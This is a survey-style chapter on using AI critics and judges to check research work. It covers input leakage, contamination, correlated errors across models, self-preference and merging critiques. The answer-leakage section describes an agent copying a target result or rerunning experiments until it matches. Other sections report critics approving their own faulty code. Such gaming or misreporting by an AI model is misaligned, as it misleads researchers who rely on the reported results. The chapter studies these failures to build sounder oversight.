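A critic's performance depends on what it is shown as well as on the model. If the input leaves out the source, the requirement or the data that would expose a fault, the critic has to guess. If it includes the generator's reasoning, an earlier verdict or the expected result, the critic may adopt a conclusion it was supposed to reach independently.

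### Faults that the artifact alone does not reveal

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) kept the critic the same and changed only what it could see. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A critic that read only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it found the error. Reading the answer more closely could not have helped, because the same answer would have been right if the passages had not mentioned the cost.

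The team tested three models on 1,100 claims, each of which had a source document. The models' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document, where 50% is chance, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but was far less accurate without the document than Gemini was with it.

Missing evidence can also cause false alarms. A critic checking a set of news summaries without the original articles flagged 93% of the false sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the articles, it flagged 84% of the false sentences and 31% of the correct ones.

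### Which evidence helps, and how much

Giving the critic more text helps only if it is the right text for the question. On another set of answers, the critic raised 12.4 false flags per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the correct source, and 20.9 with a source meant for a different question.

Showing a critic a reference answer can also mislead it. When a critic checking summaries of news articles was given a good human-written summary along with the article, its false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 70%. Two good summaries can include different facts, so the critic probably flagged correct sentences because the human summary didn't contain the same facts. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. But many research tasks are more like summarization, because a valid proof or analysis can use a different method from the reference.

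The critic kept 98% of its recall when shown only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, though it raised slightly more false flags. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by two to five percentage points. Numbering the sentences and requiring the critic to cite one for each complaint cut false flags from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no loss of recall.

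These results come from short passages. In a test on long documents, having the source barely helped. The main difficulty with a research paper may be finding the right 11% of it. For example, a search for text that resembles a claim about patient recovery could miss the appendix that explains which patients the researchers excluded.

### When acting on a critique makes the work worse

Kumar and colleagues also sent the critiques back to the generator. They used 1,080 responses to instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The generator revised each response once, and the program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the responses met. Before revision, they met 84%.

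| Feedback to the generator | Requirements met after revision |
|---|---|
| From a critic that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a critic that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

The critic that saw only the response led the generator to fix 90 requirements and break 331. In 185 of those cases, the critic had flagged a requirement that the response already met. The other 146 were side effects of edits meant to fix something else. More rounds made the responses worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68% after three rounds. Acting on only the most serious complaint reduced the damage by about 60%.

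This test was harsh because it withheld the task from the critic. But when the team showed the critic the user's request and hid only the detailed requirements, one round of feedback still lowered performance by eight percentage points. Something similar could happen in research if a critic reviews an analysis script without the study's rules for excluding data.

Results on the other tasks were more mixed. On factual questions, feedback from a critic without the source lowered scores by 3.7 points, but an instruction to revise with no feedback lowered them by 3.0, so the critique may have added no harm. On arithmetic problems, the instruction alone lowered the share of correct solutions the most, from 88% to 69%. An automatic pipeline should therefore keep the original and test whether the revision is better.

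### Context leakage

*Context leakage* occurs when the critic sees the generator's reasoning or earlier verdicts and is swayed by them. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that writes proofs for open mathematical problems. In the paper's early experiments, a model that wrote a proof and checked it in the same session tended to accept its own arguments even when they were wrong. Separate calls to the same model removed the shared context but helped only partly, because the verifier still often missed subtle flaws.

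The team gives no error rates for these early versions. In Song's experiment, a fresh session did slightly better than a single review in the old one, but the difference could have been due to chance. Starting a fresh session is a sensible precaution because it takes little effort, but the evidence does not show that it helps much on its own.

In the finished system, the verifier sees the original problem and the completed proof, but not the prover's reasoning or failed attempts. The prover sees the verifier's reports, so it can learn from them in the next round. The verifier needs the original problem because provers sometimes changed a condition and proved an easier theorem. Before checking the argument, it compares the original statement word by word with the prover's version.

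With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. That is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as 16%. The verifier also had a detailed checklist and checked citations separately, so we can't tell from this result how much the separation contributed. An and colleagues do not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

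Critics can also influence each other. In the AAAI-26 system, each stage saw the output of earlier stages, so agreement between two stages was weaker evidence than agreement between critics that had worked separately.

### What the generator's reasoning does to a verdict

Hiding the generator's reasoning from the critic can also hide the mistake that led to a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge 500 answers to factual questions, with and without the generator's reasoning. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The error rates below follow from their results.

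| Critic | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Correct answers rejected: answer only | Correct answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning made Qwen, the smallest model in the table, much more likely to accept answers and Claude much more likely to reject them. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but only because most of the answers were wrong. Its balanced accuracy fell from about 81% to 74%.

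The small generator that wrote these answers, also Qwen3-8B, often reasoned badly enough for a stronger model to notice. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning instead, every critic became more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made nearly all the critics more likely to reject the answer. The critics were therefore reacting partly to how well the reasoning read.

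Agents often attach a summary of the steps they claim to have taken. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such summaries affect a critic that has all the evidence it needs. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements and a set of customer reviews. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and a review always revealed the violation. The models were given anything from no summary to a detailed one in which the agent claimed to have double-checked the broken requirement.

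The critics caught 99.3% of the bad recommendations when shown no summary and 100% when shown the most detailed one. But longer summaries led them to reject more good recommendations. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. The increase in false alarms occurred mainly in the three open-weight models, and the two Claude Opus models barely changed.

A critic's ability to distinguish good work from bad is separate from how much doubt it needs before rejecting something. Suppose a critic rates its suspicion of each artifact from 0 to 10 and rejects everything above 6. If it lowers the threshold to 4, it will catch more faults but also reject more sound work, even though it is no better at telling them apart. The longer summaries appear to have lowered the threshold.

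Much of the problem came from how the team presented the evidence. In one version, the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, and the critic cited this as a reason in about 60% of its false alarms. Adding the names sharply reduced false alarms but did not eliminate the effect of long summaries. The equivalent for an experiment is to label each log and results file with the run that produced it.

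The two studies may differ because Tu and colleagues' critics could check a fluent argument only against their own knowledge, whereas the critics in the restaurant study could read the decisive review.

### Showing or hiding the author

A critic can also be swayed by who it thinks wrote the work. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rate their own incorrect code changes too highly, and giving them more room to reason does not reliably help. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models gave identical content an average score of about 4.9 when a label named them as the source and 4.5 when it named another model, regardless of which had produced it. Starting a fresh session may therefore do little to reduce this bias if the prompt asks the model to review "your" code.

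Naming a different model as the author may matter less when an answer is clearly right or wrong. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven models score answers to 58 questions, with and without the author's name. On the 29 factual questions, they found a statistically significant shift in scores for one of the 18 pairings of critic and author they tested, which is about what chance would produce. The results were more mixed on political questions and matters of preference. The study is too small to rule out modest effects.

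The names of human authors affect AI reviews of papers. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that AI reviewers gave higher ratings to papers whose authors were senior, came from prestigious institutions or had long publication records. These details sometimes moved a rejected paper above the acceptance threshold.

Removing authors' names is an obvious precaution, but *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that human reviewers often recognize well-known authors anyway. A model might also recognize them from the references, the link to the code, or a preprint in its training data.

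### Answer leakage

*Answer leakage* occurs when the checker sees the result it was meant to reach independently. An agent asked to reproduce an accuracy of 87% can copy the number into its report, or it can rerun the experiment until the result is close to 87%. Suppose a method's accuracy varies from run to run around an average of 85%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the paper reports 87% from a lucky run. A single new run has about a 6% chance of landing within half a point of 87%, but an agent that knows the target and keeps trying has about a 71% chance of getting that close within 20 runs. Reporting that run as a successful reproduction would be misleading even though the run is genuine, because the method's average accuracy is only 85%.

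The same problem arises when a model reads faulty code before writing tests for it, because the model may record the faulty output as the expected one.

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose publishing research as a package of files with the exact results in a separate folder, so that a reproducing agent can receive the code and the description of the method without the results. The design is sensible, but the proposal includes no measurement of how often agents copy results or how much the separation prevents copying. The separation fails if the agent can find the paper online or if a comment in the code gives the results.

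The agent should also decide how many runs to do and how to combine them before it starts. A separate script can then compare its recorded result with the published one. Pardasani and Singh propose a stricter version for scoring models, in which the critic publishes a digital fingerprint of its score before it learns who wrote the answer, so that anyone can later confirm that the score has not changed. The pipeline still has to control what the critic reads, because the fingerprint would not show whether the critic already knew who the author was.

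### Measuring a leak

*HALLMARK*, the benchmark of genuine and fabricated references, shows how to estimate the damage when such a control fails. Some of its references include a web address, which a checker could follow instead of checking the authors, title and venue. Kim and colleagues therefore meant to remove the address before any model saw the reference.

The stored files still contained the addresses, and the software removed them only when it passed a reference to a model. A script for resuming interrupted runs read the files directly and skipped that step. The team could measure the leak because it had kept a record of each prediction. In the worst-affected main result, the model was given the address in 7 of 1,119 references.

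Even if the leak changed the verdict on all seven references, Kim and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate would shift by less than one percentage point. That is true if no more than five of the seven are genuine. If all seven are genuine, the rate could shift by 7/513, or about 1.4 points, because the set contains 513 genuine references. Either shift is too small to explain the differences between models, whose false-alarm rates range from 5% to 70%.

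The team now removes the address when it creates each reference, so a new script cannot accidentally skip the step.

### Contamination

A benchmark is *contaminated* when its test items, or discussions of their errors, were in a model's training data. Benchmarks with planted errors are vulnerable even if the altered papers are new, because a model that has memorized the original may detect the change without working out why it is wrong. If a critic recognizes 30% of the planted errors from memory and finds half of the rest by reading, its measured recall would be 65%, but its recall on an unfamiliar paper would be 50%.

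Using recent papers reduces this risk, which is one reason *FLAWS* used papers from a 2025 conference. But this works only until developers train new models on those papers. Keeping test items secret helps only partly if they come from public material. In *HALLMARK*'s hidden test set, 109 of the 244 fabricated references are altered versions of genuine references in the public sets.

Some benchmarks include a *canary*, a string of characters that should not appear anywhere else. If a model can reproduce it, the model has probably trained on the benchmark. None of the models that Kim and colleagues tested reproduced the canary. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model may have learned from a file without being able to repeat the string.

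Another common test compares a model's scores on material from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. A drop after the cutoff suggests the model had memorized older items. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, show that the result depends on how the questions are written. They had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers, and tested eight models on them. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points after the cutoff.

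The team then removed words from abstracts in the same collection and asked three models to fill in the blanks. The models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers published after the cutoff. On papers from an earlier benchmark, the scores of three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points. A model may therefore have trained on a paper even if its scores on rewritten questions show no drop. Having seen the paper may not have helped with those questions, in which case the scores could still be fair.

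A drop in performance doesn't prove contamination either. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in *HALLMARK*'s main development set, but 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. It may not have known that the newer papers existed, which is a real weakness in a citation checker. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a later training cutoff, wrongly flagged only 7% of the newer references. It may handle unfamiliar papers better, or it may have seen these in training. Kim and colleagues tested whether it could name a paper's authors from its title, and they treat the results, which favored the first explanation, as preliminary evidence.

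A better test for critics would plant matched errors in papers published before and after the model's training cutoff. Asking the model to restore the original wording would also show how well it remembers each paper.

### Sending unpublished work to a model

Information in the critic's input can also leak to outsiders, even if the authors' names have been removed. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a commercial chatbot gives a copy to the company that runs it. Depending on the service and the account, the company may store the text, let employees read it or use it for training. A critic with web access can also reveal an unpublished idea through its search queries.

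Authors can usually decide whether to submit their own work to a tool, as long as their co-authors agree and the files contain no private data about participants. A reviewer doesn't have the same freedom, because the manuscript belongs to someone else.

Conference rules can differ by paper. At ICML 2026, reviewers could use a language model for limited purposes on some papers and not at all on others. The organizers of ICLR and AAAI sent papers to commercial models through their own pipelines, but that does not permit individual reviewers to upload papers to services of their choice.

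Reviewers should upload a manuscript to a company's language model only if the rules of its conference, journal or funder clearly allow it. Running an open-weight model on their own computer avoids sending the text to a company, but would still break a rule that bans all language models.

### What to show and what to withhold

The choices below are for a critic that must reach an independent verdict. A person or script can reveal the withheld material once the critic has recorded its verdict.

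| Artifact | Show the critic | Withhold until the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The full requirement, including which inputs it allows; the submitted program and the files it needs; a way to run the original unchanged | The generator's reasoning and claims to have tested the code; the author's identity; earlier reviews; the code itself, while a model writes the expected outputs for tests |
| Proofs | The exact problem; all definitions and conventions; the finished proof; the full statements of the theorems it cites | The prover's reasoning and failed attempts; the author's identity; earlier verdicts |
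| Experiments, when checking the paper against its files | The paper's claims; the code and settings; the data and exclusion rules; logs labelled by run | The generator's account of its own checks; the author's identity; earlier audits |
| Experiments, when reproducing a result | The procedure, data, code and settings; the measure to report; the number of runs, fixed in advance | The reported results, including copies in logs, comments or online; other teams' results |

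## Errors that models share

A critic can miss an error that it would have made itself, even when it sees the right evidence and none of the generator's reasoning. A *shared error* is a mistake that two models both make, so one does not catch it in the other. Two critics can also overlook the same faults, and then the second adds little.

### What correlation costs

Suppose two critics each miss a share *q* of the errors in a set of artifacts, and their misses have correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both critics miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

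*q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*).

If each critic misses 20% of the errors (*q* = 0.2), both miss the same 4% when their misses are uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and the same 12% at *r* = 0.5. The second critic therefore catches four fifths of what the first missed at *r* = 0, but only two fifths at *r* = 0.5. Correlation increases the share of errors that both miss by a larger factor when the critics are better. If each misses 5% of the errors, that share rises about tenfold, from 0.25% at *r* = 0 to 2.6% at *r* = 0.5.

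If the critics have different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, both miss

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

A second critic that is less similar to the first can be a worse choice than a more similar one if it also misses more errors. If the first critic misses 20% of the errors, adding a similar critic that also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 12% undetected. Adding a less similar critic that misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.3, leaves about 14%.

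The formula also applies to a generator and a critic. Suppose each, working alone, would answer 20% of a set of questions wrongly, again with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The critic would then be wrong on 60% of the questions that the generator got wrong, instead of the 20% expected if their errors were independent. A critic's recall on errors from other sources can therefore overstate its recall on a similar model's errors.

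### The effective number of judges

For a panel of *n* judges, the usual measure of how much independent evidence they provide is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the average of their votes is as noisy as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones.

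The formula assumes that the correlation is the same for every pair of judges. In Kohli's panel the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a method without this assumption gave almost the same answer. The formula also describes averages of votes, not the share of errors that at least one critic catches. That share matters more when the critics list faults.

Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. In Kohli's simulation, a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates was right about 94% of the time. He estimates that item difficulty explains only about 7% of the gap between the panel and the simulated judges. However, he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and some items may be hard for models but not for people.

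Changing the prompt provides less independence than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of judges to validate product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, two judges from the same family are equivalent to 1.3 independent judges, and two from different families are equivalent to 1.5. Its panel of 21 configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

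### How often models give the same wrong answer

The largest measurements of shared errors come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the recorded answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

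| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |

The random baseline favors the hypothesis of shared errors because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and would attract people too. But tempting options alone do not explain why some pairs of models agree much more than others. For example, a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

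Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, coming from the same company raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5 points when the other model had average accuracy. If a critic is replaced with the best model from another company, the new critic's errors may therefore be less independent than the change of company suggests.

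This agreement rate differs from the correlation *r*, which measures how often two models are wrong on the same items, whether or not they make the same mistake. Both affect how many errors a critic misses when it solves the problem itself and compares answers. In the earlier example, the critic was wrong on 60% of the questions that the generator got wrong. If the two gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, the critic would accept 36% of the generator's errors. For the rest of the generator's errors, the two answers would differ, which would show that at least one was wrong.

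When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever it had missed the question itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both aspects in one measure of similarity, called CAPA:

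(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The chance agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are always fully confident and are each right on 70% of four-option questions would by chance both be right on 49% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%, so their chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

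One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity between models rose with accuracy on both benchmarks tested, and harder questions explained little of the rise. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study does not show whether the trend has continued.

The same team had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team adjusted for the answering model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge can favor a related model without recognizing its style, because a judge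 that makes the same error will mark the wrong answer as correct.

### Judges of a different kind

One might expect a critic with a different design to make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, whereas an ordinary LLM judge can reason before it answers. Both kinds of judge graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had also graded.

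The team took the 84 wrong grades in which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of items, and checked how three LLM judges had graded the same items. The LLM judges gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. Larger models from the same vendors repeated Jev's confident errors almost as often.

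Not all of these are clear mistakes. Several people had graded 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. The graders may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. The Decider is itself a modified version of an LLM, Qwen3.8-27B, and its training code uses a model related to one of the three LLM judges to label artificial examples. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models are independent because their designs differ.

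### The blind spot between model families

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They compared pairs of models drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families, using five collections of true and false claims. They read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to the answer "yes" and with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

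The probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. The team fitted the probes by two methods, and the choice affects the comparison between families:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
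| False claims both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Diversity lowered the correlation but hardly changed the number of shared errors. The formula for two critics shows why. At a 20% miss rate, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the more distant model misses 25% instead of 20%, the share rises back to 9.5%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than checking whether the models come from different companies.

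Measuring shared errors normally requires an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues show that contradictions can reveal some shared errors without one. They ask each model separately about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

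Suppose two models assess 100 pairs of contradictory claims, each with one true claim and one false claim, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, a contradiction check shows that they share at least six errors. In the other four pairs, at least one model may have accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent but wrong. When both models do this, their verdicts look exactly like agreement on a correct answer, so no contradiction check can detect the error.

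On three of the collections, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but contradictions proved only 2% to 11% false. The check also fails if someone writes a pair in which both claims are true or both are false. In research, it would suit narrow questions, such as whether a bound increases or decreases with sample size, better than a verdict on a whole proof.

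The contradictions give a minimum number of shared errors but do not locate the rest. To find more of them, the team took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them. Of the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random sample. Detectors trained on labelled shared errors worked well on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on new collections. Reading both models' activations together worked no better than reading those of the better model alone. For a user who can make only one improvement, finding a more accurate critic is therefore probably a better choice than building a detector of shared errors.

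The study used fixed claims, not text that one of the models had written. Errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work.

### Preference for a model's own text

A model can also rate its own work too highly because it favors that work over equally good work by others. This *self-preference* is easy to confuse with shared error, since in both cases the model approves its own mistakes. But if another model had made the same mistake, a critic with a shared error would still accept it, while a critic with only self-preference would judge it more harshly.

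In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which an LLM judge had to choose between its own wrong or inferior answer and a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, and measured whether the judge chose the worse answer less often.

On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. It had trouble with those questions whoever had written the answer. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Across all the experiments, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared after this comparison. The findings were similar when the comparison used only models that gave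 the same wrong answer as the judge, which is the closest match to a shared error.

Other results are more consistent with self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked LLM judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check the verdicts. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5, rather than an unrelated model, had written the program. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8. GPT-5 judged about 97% of all tests correctly, so its ratio compares small error rates.

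One explanation is that strong models fail only on hard cases, where any judge would struggle. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared programs of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Shared error could still explain the ratio, because GPT-5 may misread a requirement the same way when writing a program and when judging it, even if other judges find the case no harder than usual. Giving GPT-5 another model's program with the same misreading would show whether the ratio is due to the misreading or to GPT-5 having written the program.

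*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has the same ambiguity. Every judge in the study ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, even when it was not told who wrote them. Revealing the writers' names made the effect about 8% smaller. The cause may be self-preference, but a judge that has learned a medical error would also favor answers that repeat it.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models select ingredients for a story from a fixed list, then judge their own and each other's selections. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared when the analysis controlled for selection quality and judge leniency and excluded two judges that gave mostly two adjacent scores. Judges still gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, as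 described earlier. Hiding the author can therefore prevent bias caused by the label, but not errors the critic would make regardless of the label.

### Does a second model help?

The obvious remedy is to have a different model do the review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested it on the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from his earlier experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. He added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 900 review sessions under ten conditions. He distinguishes four kinds of independence between a generator and a reviewer:

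- *Context*: the reviewer does not see the conversation that produced the artifact.
- *Temporal*: the reviewer works in a single pass, with no memory of earlier reviews.
- *Structural*: the reviewer is not subordinate to the generator.
- *Model*: the reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer.

The paper treats hiding the original request from the reviewer as a separate choice. In its main comparison, every reviewer worked in a fresh session and saw only the artifact.

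A single review by GPT-5.4 did not clearly beat one by Claude, and Gemini Flash scored no higher than Claude, so using a different model was not enough by itself. Song found a benefit when he combined two reviews. One of his comparisons leaves out an artifact because a GPT-5.4 session failed.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
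| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4, 29 artifacts | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 29 artifacts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two reviews by Claude, but not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Its advantage over the GPT-5.4 pair was 4.1 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 2 to a gain of 10. Much of the improvement over the Claude pair may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer than Claude, rather than from combining different models.

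The correlation can also be estimated directly from the counts. Of the 150 errors, Claude found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35, so both missed 65. Two independent reviewers with the same detection rates would both have missed about 54. By the formula for unequal critics, the correlation between the two models' misses is about 0.31. A research group can make the same calculation for any pair of critics that it tests on planted errors.

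The comparison has weaknesses that could affect the size of the difference it found. Song's audit found that the records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output. In one run of reviews in the original session, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run and treats the other Claude records, including those in the table, as unverified. GPT-5.4 worked through an agent that could read files, and nobody recorded which folder it could access. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files, but that does not prove it never saw them.

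Song used an automatic matcher to identify which errors each review had found and did not check the results by hand. The matcher could credit a review for the right line number even if the criticism was wrong. It also compared keywords with an answer key in Korean, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English. This mismatch may have lowered Claude's score and exaggerated the advantage of the mixed pair. The three Claude runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Even so, the worst mixed pair in any combination of runs found 44.7% of the errors, slightly more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

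The experiment shows that these two models noticed partly different faults. It does not separate a difference between models from a difference in ability, because GPT-5.4 was the only strong outside reviewer and Claude had written every artifact. It also provides little evidence about whether a critic catches a generator's genuine misconceptions. Claude planted the errors on purpose in separate sessions, so it could recognize them as errors when it wrote them, whereas a misconception would look correct to it.

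In a better test, two models would each produce work and review both sets, and people would identify the errors that arose naturally. Suppose model A catches 50% of the errors in A's work and 50% of those in B's, while B catches 70% of both. B is then the better critic. If A instead catches 40% of its own errors and 60% of B's, while B catches 75% of A's errors and 65% of its own, each model does worse on its own work than the other model's results would predict. Hiding which model produced each piece would rule out an effect of labels. Giving each critic the same errors in reworded form would help show whether the remaining gap comes from shared mistakes or from a preference for familiar text.

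## The integrator: merging critiques and revising the work

An integrator matches findings that describe the same fault, tests each finding against the artifact, settles conflicts between critics, decides what to change, and revises the work or instructs the generator to do so. If it discards a correct finding or acts on a false one, the pipeline's output may be worse than its best critic's report, or even worse than the original draft.

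### Matching and testing findings

Critics word things differently, so without matching, three reports of one fault look like three faults, and agreement can go unnoticed. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that search existing software for bugs, matches reports in two stages. A filter compares pairs of reports on six measures of similarity and keeps a pair if it reaches the threshold on any of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash then reads both reports and decides whether they describe the same bug. The filter has to be lenient because the pairs it drops never reach Gemini. In a test, it kept 472 of 474 known duplicates. Merging ten runs by GPT-5.6 Luna reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472, and the 180,287 comparisons cost $1,007.

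Merging two different faults is the worse mistake, because the integrator loses one of them. For example, "the sample is too small" and "the sample leaves out the sickest patients" are both about the sample, but collecting more data the same way would fix only the first.

Agreement between critics does not replace a test. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a method for finding security flaws, reports a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some of them had the job of attacking the claim. A single experiment on the software refuted it.

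How the integrator should check a finding depends on what the critic claims. If a critic claims that a program crashes on some input, the integrator can run the program on that input. If a critic claims that a paper omits a number, the integrator can search the paper for it. Farrag advises developers to compare a reported fault with the requirement before blocking a change, and to try the proposed fix on the case the critic cited. These checks matter most when few of the submitted programs are buggy, because a larger share of the rejections are then false.

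### One critic of five is right

Suppose a lab report states that an instrument processed one batch of 120 samples at 20 per hour and another batch at 60 per hour, and gives the average rate as 40 per hour. A footnote adds that the second batch also had 120 samples. Four of five critics average the two rates, get 40 and accept the figure. The fifth works out that the batches took six hours and two hours, so the instrument processed 240 samples in eight hours, or 30 per hour. Three of the other four also wrongly object that the report never gives the size of the second batch.

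The common ways of merging treat these findings differently:

- *Union* keeps everything that any critic reports. It keeps the correct objection to the average and the false objection about the batch size.
- *Majority vote* keeps what at least three critics report. It keeps the false objection and drops the correct one.
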